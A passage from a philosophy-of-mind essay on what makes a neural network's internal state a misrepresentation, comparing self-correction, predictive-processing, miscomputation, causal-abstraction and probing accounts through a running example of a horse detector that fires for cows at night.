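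Bielecka's book treats detectable error as incoherence. In the horse network, for example, the horse detector might fire while another state indicates horns, and some mechanism might respond to the conflict by gathering more evidence and suppressing one of the two states. Brandom would see only causal links between the states. But a mechanism that reliably works to resolve conflicts resembles a person withdrawing a claim more closely than a simple link between "horse" and "mammal" does. This leaves open whether detecting a conflict makes a state wrong or only gives us evidence that it was. Fodor used such detection as evidence, observing that frogs will snap at pellets forever, while a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can recover from the mistake.

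### Where the corrections are heading

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, requires that the system not only detect an error but also tend to revise the representation so that it makes the error less often. The representation's content is whatever property it is systematically likely to indicate better in the system's environment if error-correcting learning revises it at all.

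When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger, she called it a "big kitty". She could not yet tell cats from tigers, so on a theory based on her abilities at the time, her representation might have meant "cat or tiger". But children reliably learn to distinguish the two once they discover the mistake. Buckner concludes that her representation already meant "cat", and that she was wrong about the tiger.

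To show how a system could correct itself without a teacher, he uses Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a *predictive autoencoder*, which takes in a pattern of sensory features, passes it through a middle layer with fewer units than the input, and predicts the next pattern. It then measures the distance between the predicted and actual patterns and adjusts its weights to reduce it. These adjustments push the internal states for two patterns apart if the patterns lead to different outcomes. The narrow middle layer pushes the states for patterns with the same consequences together, because giving them similar states saves resources. Over time, the states settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, and in a simple animal's environment these clusters often correspond to natural kinds.

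Buckner argues that this isn't circular, because the system can correct its "duck" state without first establishing that there was no duck. It only has to check simpler features. When a plastic decoy activates the state, the system predicts quacking and feathers, and the quacking never comes. The system can detect this error without first determining what its representation will eventually indicate. A revision also isn't correct just because the system made it. A bad revision tends to cause more prediction errors, and so further revisions, until the system reaches a stable solution.

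This reply assumes that the states for quacking and feathers already have content. Buckner thinks content comes in tiers, and the simpler states get theirs from evolution or basic learning. His theory therefore builds on backward-looking functions rather than replacing them. It also requires error correction to be "properly functioning", and if history determines what counts as proper functioning, the theory relies on the past there too.

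Buckner excludes learning from an external signal that supplies the right answers, because a programmer or oracle would then set the standard that the theory is meant to explain. That seems to exclude the training of the original horse classifier, which learned from labels that people had written. Next-frame prediction avoids the problem because the video itself supplies the answers.

The theory also suggests experiments. When a raven hides food differently because a rival is watching, it may represent that the rival can *see*, or it may respond only to the direction of the rival's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had watched an experimenter hide. The ravens later hid their own food in a room with the peephole open, while a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven. Even with no gaze to follow, they behaved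 as they did when a rival was visible, and differently from when the window was covered and the peephole closed. Buckner takes their use of this new cue as evidence that they represented seeing all along, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue similarly proposes defining a thing's function by the selection it *will* face. Suppose a brain region fires for horses and also for a cow at night, and a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns." On this definition, if the region then stops firing for such cows, it was malfunctioning when it fired for the cow. If future selection favours firing for both, it is a working horse-or-cow-at-night detector.

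This solves the problem of a past that contained no cows at night, but it makes present error depend on later events. If the stud farm retrains its copy of the network next week to ignore cows, that copy is wrong about the cow today, while an identical copy that the road authority retrains to fire for all large animals is right about the same cow. If someone deletes a third copy tonight, no future selection can determine whether it was right. Buckner's version is more stable because it depends on what learning is likely to do, whether or not the learning happens. The friend in the example also corrects the region by speaking, so this future selection includes a communicative norm.

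### A divergence that the system can reduce

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, offer a numerical measure of error. They start from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to minimise its prediction errors. Such a system has a *generative model*, which gives the probability of each possible cause and of the input that each cause would produce. Together with Bayes' rule, the model implies a *posterior*, p(h | e), which is the probability of each hypothesis h given the evidence e. This is often too hard to calculate, so the system makes a quick estimate, q(h). Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation by the divergence between the two:

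KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) × log₂ [q(h) / p(h | e)].

Suppose that the quick estimate for a dark shape is 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "cow". The generative model allows for how many cows are out at night and how they look in poor light, and its posterior is only 0.3 for "horse" and 0.7 for "cow". The divergence is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 1.43 − 0.28 = 1.15 bits.

If the estimate matched the posterior, the divergence would be zero.

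It may seem that the system needs to know the posterior to reduce its distance from it. In fact it only needs the joint probability of each hypothesis and the evidence, which is the hypothesis's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the input. Say this is 0.03 for "horse" and 0.07 for "cow". The input then has a probability of 0.10, whose logarithm is −3.32 bits. The system can calculate

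L = Σ q(h) × log₂ [p(e, h) / q(h)],

which is −4.47 bits for the quick estimate. L and the divergence always add up to −3.32, so any change to the estimate that raises L reduces the divergence by the same amount. This is why Kiefer and Hohwy describe the measure as accessible from the animal's own perspective.

However, the generative model may be wrong. Suppose its posterior for "horse" is also 0.9, because the model was built from daytime experience, while only one in twenty animals that look like this at night is a horse. The quick estimate and the posterior agree, so the internal divergence is zero and the system has no error by this measure, even though it is badly wrong about what is in the field.

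Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an objective measure, which compares the posterior with the actual probabilities of the causes, c(h). Here it is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 3.43 bits.

An outside observer could in principle calculate this, but the system can't, because it has no independent access to c. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal measure to track the objective one over time, since the world determines the input the model learns from.

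Even the objective measure concerns averages. A perfect model would give "horse" a probability of 0.05 here and have a divergence of zero on both measures, but it would still favour "cow" for the one animal in twenty that is a horse. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that even very likely hypotheses are sometimes false, and "cow" is false in this case just because the animal is a horse.

This suggests that requiring a state to be wrong "by its own lights" conflates two demands. The system's own organisation may have to determine how the state represents the world, but it needn't also determine whether that representation is true. On Kiefer and Hohwy's theory, a state gets its content from its role in a model whose structure resembles the world's causal structure, so the state can be false even if the system never detects the error.

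Kiefer and Hohwy also have an unusual response to the disjunction problem. A system with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis, instead of separate ones for dogs and sheep, may do well in dim light, but it will predict one blurred range of sizes and face shapes where there are two. Over time it makes more prediction errors than a system that separates them. So Kiefer and Hohwy say that applying the hypothesis to a sheep involves some misrepresentation, even though a sheep is a dog or a sheep. Widening the content then no longer removes the error, because the widened category simplifies the world too much. A single "horse or cow at night" hypothesis would have the same fault, but a system that keeps "horse" and "cow" as separate hypotheses and is unsure which is true would not.

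### Correction without learning

Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they release it, which seems to matter a great deal in Buckner's theory. He insists that a system that can't improve, even when it gets good evidence of its errors, shouldn't be assigned more ambitious content than its best discriminations support. His slogan is "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents." If a frozen horse detector fires for certain cows, it will keep doing so, so its content would be something like "looks like a horse", and it would be right about those cows.

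Buckner's definition includes the words "if it is revised at all", and developers could resume training. But the program that adjusts the weights isn't running in the deployed network. The detector may still mean "horse" if we count that program as part of the system; otherwise, the detector is like the frog's state.

Suppose the detector fires for a cow, and any later frame would show the cow clearly. The accounts differ on three kinds of network.

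| | Labels single images | Predicts video, weights frozen | Predicts video, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch test | No prediction to fail | Wrong, if it confidently predicts a horse | Wrong, if it confidently predicts a horse |
| Bielecka's detectable error | Nothing registers a conflict | Detectable, if some part registers the conflict | Detectable, if some part registers the conflict |
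| Buckner | "Looks like a horse", so no error | Probably the same | Wrong, if learning leads towards "horse" |
| Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure | No generative model to compare | Wrong, if estimate and posterior differ | Wrong, if estimate and posterior differ |

Language models complicate the second column because they can correct themselves within a context, the text they are currently processing. Suppose a story describes a horse in a dark field and then mentions its horns. A model with frozen weights may write that the animal was a cow after all. It has corrected one judgement, but its tendency to make that judgement is unchanged, so it can make the same mistake in the next conversation. This satisfies an account that requires only detection, but it satisfies Buckner's only if temporary changes count. For example, if a user tells the model that cows on this farm look like horses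 at night, it may respond differently to every dark shape for the rest of the conversation. Perhaps its state then has forward-looking content that lasts as long as the context.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui 2025) tested 14 open language models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length before answering. It placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models often corrected an error in the user's message but not in their own answer. Tsui calls this a blind spot and reports an average of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. So the models had much of the ability they needed but required an outside prompt to use it, and theories of self-correction don't tell us whether such an ability is the system's own. The errors were also errors in text, and correcting them doesn't show that any internal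 state had been wrong.

Jack Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, came closer to internal detection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He forced an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended when Lindsey had also added a vector for the word's concept to its earlier activations. It therefore seems to have compared the word with its own earlier states, not just with the surrounding text. This ability was unreliable. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected concepts into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the most favourable layer and injection strength.

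The experiment with the forced word also shows the gap in Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure. The check compares one thing inside the system with another, so changing the earlier state to match the word removed the conflict, even though the word was still just as out of place. Sprevak and Fallon report that Patrick Butlin finds some evidence that language models represent their own internal states but doesn't think it conclusive.

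### Errors that go unnoticed

Hess's chicks kept missing their targets for days while they wore prism goggles. If error required detection or revision, we might have to say that their visual systems correctly represented something other than the target's direction. It seems much more plausible that these systems misrepresented the direction without detecting the error.

Buckner can reasonably allow the chicks a simpler kind of content, with a standard that comes from evolution, but this gives up the claim that *all* misrepresentation depends on self-correction. The same applies to the horse classifier. If its detector misrepresents the ten cows despite having no way to notice the error, something other than its own corrections must make this a misrepresentation. Self-correction would then explain how some systems acquire more ambitious contents and how they can discover their errors.

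The opposite difficulty is that a system can detect a conflict and resolve it the wrong way. One commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue describes ghost hunters who have learned to treat certain instrument readings as signs of a ghost. The readings, interpreted this way, agree with their theory, so greater coherence only makes them more confident. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a Polish commentary on Bielecka's book, considers whether the drive towards coherence can produce false representations. It argues that the apparent counterexamples don't undermine coherence as a basis for what it calls "epistemic hygiene". This may be right as advice on how to look for errors, since a system that ignored its conflicts would probably do worse, but it doesn't explain what an error is.

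Buckner's reply that bad revisions cause further errors works only if the environment exposes the bad revisions. In a field where cows appear only in the dark and nobody has a torch, the video network might never receive evidence that separates these cows from horses. Treating them alike would then not increase its prediction error, and its narrow middle layer would make it likely to use a single state for both. On Buckner's theory, the state's content in this environment may be "horse or cow at night". Whether the network is wrong about the cow would depend on whether anyone ever brings a torch. The network might also keep itself from getting the evidence. Kiefer and Hohwy's systems can reduce prediction error by acting to get the input they expect, so one that could move its own camera might look away from dark shapes.

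A language model learns from text. If most of the writers in its training data believed that the Earth was flat, further training on the same data would make a state that tracked this belief track it more closely. Unless the state is about what the writers believed rather than about the Earth, each correction would take it further from the truth, and no one could tell this from the prediction errors.

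## The view that the computation supplies the standard

A pocket calculator that shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57 has gone wrong, even if nobody looks at the display and the calculator never detects or corrects the error. This seems to be because the calculator should compute addition, and the sum is 125. The calculator is subject to a computational norm, a standard set by the function or algorithm that a system is taken to compute. Likewise, if the horse detector should compute some function of the image, it is wrong whenever it returns a value that the function doesn't assign to that image, whether or not there is a speaker or a later correction.

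### When a machine computes wrongly

Philosophers call this kind of failure miscomputation. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, defines it as computing in a way that violates a computational norm. A calculator with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing at all. A theory of miscomputation therefore has to explain both what the machine should compute and what it is computing instead.

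Gualtiero Piccinini gives one of the leading accounts, which *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) sets out and then argues against. For Piccinini, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. The digits can be voltages or anything else that the machine's parts respond to in the right way. A machine miscomputes when it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow". Since "function" here means what a part is for, a logic gate can fail to compute AND much as a heart can fail to pump.

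Piccinini lists five standards that a machine might fall short of. The table gives an example of each for the horse network, with Dewhurst's diagnosis.

| Standard | A failure in the horse network | Dewhurst's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers intended | They wanted a horse detector, but it also fires for cows at night | Design error |
| The designers' blueprint | Somebody copies the weights wrongly when installing the network | Manufacturing error |
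| What was actually built | A damaged chip gives the wrong result for a multiplication | Hardware malfunction |
| Correct programming | The code reads the image's colours in the wrong order | Programming error |
| Correct use | Somebody feeds the network sound recordings | User error |

Fresco and Primiero (2013) offer a similar taxonomy in *Miscomputation*, in which malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. They separate errors of design from errors of functioning, and hold that a system itself can make only errors of functioning.

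The ten cows belong in the first row. Every multiplication in the network comes out as the weights require, so nothing has malfunctioned, and the engineers just didn't get the detector they wanted. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) reach a related conclusion about software in general in *On malfunctioning software*. In their terms, an artefact *dysfunctions* if it doesn't do what it is supposed to, and *misfunctions* if it may do that but sometimes also has unwanted effects. They argue that software, considered as a type, can misfunction in a limited sense but can't dysfunction.

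Dewhurst goes further. In an earlier reply to Fresco and Primiero, *Mechanistic miscomputation*, he argued only that somebody else's error, such as a programmer's, can't make a physically sound machine miscompute. By 2020 he had concluded that broken machines don't miscompute either. His example is an AND gate, which should output a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. Suppose the gate becomes too sensitive, so that one high input is enough. Dewhurst says it now computes OR correctly, because a gate follows a rule only in the sense that it responds as its physical structure determines, and that structure has changed. We can still call the gate broken, but this only describes a fault in its hardware.

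Kripke likewise noted that a faulty calculator computes some function perfectly, and took this to show that the device alone can't set a standard. Dewhurst concludes instead that there is no computational error to explain. On his view, the horse detector flawlessly computes a function that returns 1 for horses and for cows at night.

Tucker still allows for error by distinguishing a machine's *actual* function from its *proper* function. As Dewhurst reports, the actual function depends only on the machine's physical structure, while the proper function depends on outside facts, such as its selection history or its designer's intentions. The machine miscomputes when the two differ. This seems to describe the broken gate well, but the standard then comes from history or from people, and the computation only makes it precise. The same is true of Piccinini's account, since he allows designers'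 intentions and users' purposes to give a machine the function of computing something.

### A correct sum of wrong readings

A machine can compute exactly what it should and still be wrong about the world. Suppose two warehouse scales send their readings to an adder. One crate weighs 12 kg and the other 10 kg, but the second scale reads 3 kg too high. The adder receives 12 and 13 and correctly outputs 25, although the crates weigh 22 kg in total. If the adder also had a fault that subtracted 3 from every total, it would output 22, and would be right about the crates because it miscomputed.

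One could reply that the adder and the scales together have the function of giving the crates' total weight, and that this larger system has failed. That is reasonable, but this description of the function refers to crates, and nothing in the arithmetic determines that 25 is about crates. The horse detector raises the same difficulty. If its function is to compare a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold, it does so correctly for all 1,000 images. If its function is to return 1 for images of horses and 0 for the rest, it is wrong ten times, but we have put the content "horse" into the function ourselves.

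Some philosophers hold that only a system that represents something can compute. Dewhurst allows that, on their view, a misrepresentation caused by a malfunction might count as a miscomputation. But anyone who explains miscomputation this way can't then use it to explain misrepresentation.

### Egan's two kinds of content

Frances Egan's account begins with the difference between computing correctly and being right about the world. She distinguishes *mathematical content*, which comes from the function a mechanism computes, from *cognitive content*, which concerns things in the environment. One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. It takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and calculates how sharply it changes across the image. The filter's inputs represent the arguments of a mathematical function and its outputs represent the values, and this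 would still be true if the same mechanism were part of an ear. Similarly, the brain may guide a hand to a cup by subtracting one vector from another, and a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure.

Vision scientists also say that some states in this process represent the edges of objects. Egan regards this as a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mathematics to what the scientists want to explain, such as an animal's ability to see where things are. The theory itself includes the function, the algorithm and some general facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in intensity often occur at the boundaries of objects. She thinks these are enough to explain the animal's success without calling anything a representation of an edge.

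In low light, the mechanism may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It still computes its usual function, but in these conditions that isn't enough for seeing what is there. Egan says the mechanism misrepresents the shadow as an edge, but only relative to the task of seeing. Similarly, when the horse detector responds to a cow at night, it still computes its usual function, and we can call the result an error only relative to some ability we want to explain, such as the network's ability to find horses.

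Scientists can thus use the gloss to sort a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. In reply to a reader, she says a theorist may take a frog's state to mean "fly" when explaining the frog's role in its environment, "food" when explaining its survival, or "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the mechanism works. Snapping at a lead pellet would be a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third, and Egan thinks no natural relation determines which reading is right.

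Egan's story about a visual mechanism called Visua bears directly on the disjunction problem. Visua's states track edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism track shadows. A textbook for both planets describes the states as representing "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Egan considers this content as scientifically respectable as "edge", but the textbook sells badly on Earth because readers there want to know how they see edges. She could say the same about "horse or cow at night". Nothing in the network rules out that content, but researchers who want to know how the network finds horses have good reason to prefer "horse".

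Mathematical content can also be false. Egan says a malfunctioning device may misrepresent the output of the function it computes. She then needs to explain why a damaged adder is computing addition badly rather than some other function well. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that content about the world may be needed to settle which function a device computes. Consider a gate that outputs a high voltage if either of its inputs is high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes OR. If a low voltage stands for 1, the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir describes two ways of connecting the gate to pressure sensors and an arm, one in which OR explains the arm's movements and one in which AND does.

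This is a problem for Egan's claim that the function belongs to the theory and not to the gloss. It matters less for error, because changing the labels doesn't change which outputs are mistakes. Suppose the gate should output a high voltage when exactly one input is high, but outputs a low one. It then gets OR wrong on one labelling and AND wrong on the other. We still need to explain why it should output a high voltage. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin (2024) objects more broadly that mathematical contents don't meet widely accepted requirements for any theory of content.

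Egan's account fits scientists' practice well and explains why arguments about the frog seem never to be settled. But it places the standard for errors about horses outside the network, in what researchers want to explain. She also applies the account to mental states in general, including the researchers' own. It is hard to see how it could fully explain those, since giving a gloss seems to require thoughts that already have content.

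### Matching a network to an algorithm

An algorithm can provide a more detailed standard than a function, because its intermediate steps have correct values too. If a network follows an algorithm, perhaps its internal states can be right or wrong about those steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* develops this idea with a task called hierarchical equality. A person sees two pairs of shapes and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither.

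One algorithm for the task takes four inputs, A1 to A4, and has three steps:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, and otherwise 0

For the sequence (circle, circle, star, moon), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. If the inputs stand for shapes, the natural content for B2 = 1 is "the second pair matches". The paper's question is how the intermediate steps could get their contents, assuming the inputs and outputs already have theirs.

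To claim that a network follows this algorithm, researchers need a map τ from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. It isn't enough for the map to give the right values when the network runs normally. It also has to give the right values after interventions:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that. When such a map exists, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

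The paper gives a small network whose inputs x₁ to x₄ are zeros and ones. Two units in its first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the first pair matches, both are 0; if not, one of them is 1. The map therefore sets B1 to 1 when these two units have equal activations. Two more units do the same for the second pair and give B2. Let d₁ and d₂ be the sums of the two units for each pair, so that each is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The later layers then compute

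Y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂)).

Y is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so the map sets C to 1 when Y is 0.

Researchers test such a map with *interchange interventions*, in which they copy part of the network's state from one run into another. Suppose the main input is 1, 1, 1, 0. Only the first pair matches, so C should be 0. The researchers also run the network on 0, 1, 0, 0, where the second pair matches, and copy the two units for B2 from this run into the main one. The algorithm predicts that C will change to 1, because B1 and B2 are now both 1. In the network, d₁ and d₂ are now both 0, so Y is 0 and the prediction is correct. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

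Geiger and colleagues (2024) found no set of units that they could treat as B1 or B2 in a network trained on the task by gradient descent. But after they rotated the space of a layer's activations, they could recover the algorithm from directions in that space. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

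It is less clear that more elaborate maps should count. The paper describes a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches, D1, and the final answer, D2, but has no separate step for the second pair. We can still work out B2, whether the second pair matches, because it is true exactly when D1 equals D2. But a researcher can't intervene on B1 and B2 separately just by fixing D1 or D2, because some of these interventions require changing which inputs D2 depends on. We may doubt that someone using this circuit represents the second pair as matching, even though we can use a suitable map to find the value of B2.

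### A wrong value in the middle

Now suppose that each of the four shapes in an input can be any of ten, which makes 10,000 possible inputs. A trained network follows the algorithm except when the third shape is a hexagon and the fourth is an octagon. It then enters the state it normally enters when the second pair matches. This happens for 100 inputs, one for each possible first pair. On all of them, B2 is 1 when it should be 0, and the network gives the wrong answer.

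The network seems to misrepresent the hexagon and the octagon as the same shape, and researchers can check that this causes its wrong answer. If they replace the state for B2 with the one from an ordinary mismatched pair, the network gets the answer right. The replacement might not help if the error came from a later step that also used the shapes directly. This is the most promising case so far for a computational standard, because it concerns an internal state and doesn't require anybody to correct the network.

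However, another algorithm fits the network even better. Let B2* be 1 if the second pair matches *or* consists of a hexagon and then an octagon. A rival algorithm that uses B2* instead of B2 gives the network's actual output for all 10,000 inputs. If researchers choose pairs of runs at random and copy the state for the second pair from one run into the other, the original algorithm makes a wrong prediction whenever the copied state comes from a hexagon and an octagon, so its accuracy is 99%, while the rival's is 100%. The paper acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the network implements the rival. But by the rival's standard the network's internal state was correct, so the disjunction problem returns.

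The figures for the horse detector are the same. Suppose the later layers output "horse" exactly when the detector fires. Suppose also that researchers copy the detector's state from each of the 1,000 images into a run on some other image. An algorithm whose variable means "horse" predicts 990 of the outputs correctly, while one whose variable means "horse or cow at night" predicts all 1,000. Choosing the most accurate algorithm removes the errors, just as choosing the best correlate did.

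We could exclude the rivals by considering only algorithms that solve the task. The algorithm with B2* gives wrong answers to hierarchical equality, and the one with "horse or cow at night" labels ten cows as horses. This works, but the standard then comes from the task, which people chose. For the road authority, whose task is to find large animals, the rule would select an algorithm whose variable means "large animal", and the detector would be right to fire for the ten cows. Whether the same weights are wrong about those cows would therefore depend on the task.

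### When any network fits any algorithm

The choice of map creates a further problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any invertible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
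- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, a complicated enough map can recover any variable from that pattern, even one the network never computes. And if each output has some pattern that leads to it, the map can always supply one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

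Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a small network that had learned hierarchical equality. Rotations found B1 and B2 easily in the early layers but much less well in the third, while more flexible, non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first input and works out the answer from there, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

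They then tested language models on a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned to do this, yet an algorithm for the task was a perfect fit for randomly initialised models of every size. The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, while researchers who allow every map can learn nothing from a good fit.

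The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't apply directly to the network that confuses hexagons with octagons. But we can treat whatever that network does as the task. If the other assumptions hold, the network then implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs. In some of these algorithms, B2 is always correct and a later step introduces the mistake. Without a limit on maps, there would be no fact about which internal state was wrong, even if everyone agreed that the network's answer was wrong.

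### Simplicity and generalisation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and says that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm, because researchers could in principle use the algorithm to control the network. But it denies that all these algorithms explain the network's behaviour equally well. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

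Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she uses the algorithm with B1 and B2, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, her internal state probably didn't represent sameness in general. Similarly, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped them predict how a language model would handle changed versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

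Poor generalisation also counts against some of the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. A map tested on names that weren't in its training data had low accuracy, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. Linear maps did better in another respect, since their accuracy rose as the largest language model learned the task, while a complex map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Not all networks store information linearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector, not just its direction.

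These tests are good at excluding contrived maps but much worse at excluding contrived algorithms. The algorithm with B2* needs no strange map because it uses the same internal state as the original. It makes the same predictions about arrows and better ones about the next hexagon and octagon. If the network reliably confuses the two shapes, anyone who wants to predict its answers should include the confusion in the algorithm.

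The paper also appeals to simplicity. B2 is simpler than B2*, but simplicity has to be weighed against fit. One common approach is to prefer whichever algorithm gives the shortest total description of the network's behaviour, including a list of the cases the algorithm gets wrong. About ten in 1,000 random inputs should have a hexagon followed by an octagon. Identifying which ten are exceptions to B2 takes about 78 bits. Adding the exception to the algorithm takes only about 6.5 bits, enough to pick out one of the 90 possible mismatched pairs. B2* therefore gives the shorter total description.

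With only 20 inputs and one exception, the comparison gives the opposite result, because identifying the exception takes only 4.3 bits. Under this kind of simplicity, rare or irregular failures count as errors, while systematic ones, such as the horse detector's response to cows at night, become part of the content. We could still prefer the shorter algorithm and tolerate its poorer fit, as scientists often do with idealised models. According to the paper, such choices depend on what we want to explain, a view close to Egan's.

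It also suggests that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. The original algorithm would then be an ideal that the network moves towards, as on Buckner's theory. If the network keeps training on hierarchical equality, the hexagon and the octagon will keep increasing its loss, so the exception will probably disappear. The rival algorithm gives us no reason to expect this, so the simpler algorithm captures something about the network that the more accurate one misses. But it does so because of how the network learns, and if nobody updates the weights again, the network will keep treating the hexagon and the octagon as a match.

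## Whether experiments can tell an error from a different content

Even if we settled what would make the horse detector wrong about a cow at night, we would still have to find out whether a particular detector is wrong or correctly represents something other than horses. We can't tell from the record of its firings alone. But researchers can change an internal state and watch how the rest of the network responds, and several have tried to turn this into a test for misrepresentation.

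### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into an internal state, and a downstream part, which turns the state into an output. She specifies a task and a measure of how good each output is. In her view, the network's states represent a property, such as whether there is a horse, if they meet three criteria. They carry information about the property, the network uses this information for the task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition, and turns each into an experiment.

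To find out whether internal states carry information about a property, researchers train a probe on some inputs and test it on others. The probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains given the state, so a low loss guarantees that the states carry at least a certain amount of information about the property.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers change a state so that probes become less certain about the property but give nearly the same answers about everything else. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits what is missing. Suppose a language model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability of coming next and "are" 1%. If researchers have removed the information that the subject is singular, the model should give each word about 50%. If it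 switches from "is" to "was" instead, they have probably disturbed something else.

The test for misrepresentation starts from a failure. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that one of its states misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the state so that probes move towards reading the word as a noun, and again tries to leave other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence's being grammatical, the state misrepresented the word. The change *a* has to satisfy

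KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h)),

where h is the state, p is the correct answer and g is a probe's reading. For example, if a probe gave "noun" a probability of 0.1 before the change and 0.8 after it, the divergence would fall from 3.32 bits to 0.32.

This has to hold for every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the downstream part reads the state, and each probe is only a proxy for it. Researchers also cannot check every other property. Harding regards the full test as an ideal that experiments approximate, for instance by training several probes and comparing each change with random changes of the same size.

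Suppose the network with the horse detector outputs "horse" for a cow at night, but correctly outputs "no horse" when researchers switch the detector off. This shows that the detector misrepresented the cow only if the detector represents the property "horse". The researchers chose that property. They could have chosen "horse or cow at night", which also passes the tests for information and use, and then the detector's original value for the cow would be correct.

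Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone doesn't help here, because a detector that is only on or off can't change its value for "horse" without changing its value for "horse or cow at night". She suggests that when researchers can't separate two properties in this way, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the network represents. The stipulated task can still favour one, since switching the detector off would help the stud farm and harm the road authority. Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and says she wants to avoid the question of whether content is independent of human interpretation.

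The test can also miss errors. *Representation in large language models* describes a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve the performance of a driver who uses only the highways, so by Harding's test the map doesn't misrepresent those streets.

### Repairing an error and planting one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the same three criteria but describe a different test for misrepresentation. Researchers take the network's state for an input where that state carries no useful information about the property, such as a picture of an empty field, and copy into it the information from the state for a picture of a horse. If this predictably makes the network more likely to mistake the field for a horse, the network can misrepresent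 horses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise the criterion as "representations can be causally intervened on", in the sense used in work on causal abstraction.

This seems too weak to test for error. It shows that the state controls the output, but a planted horse state would be false of the empty field whether it meant "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

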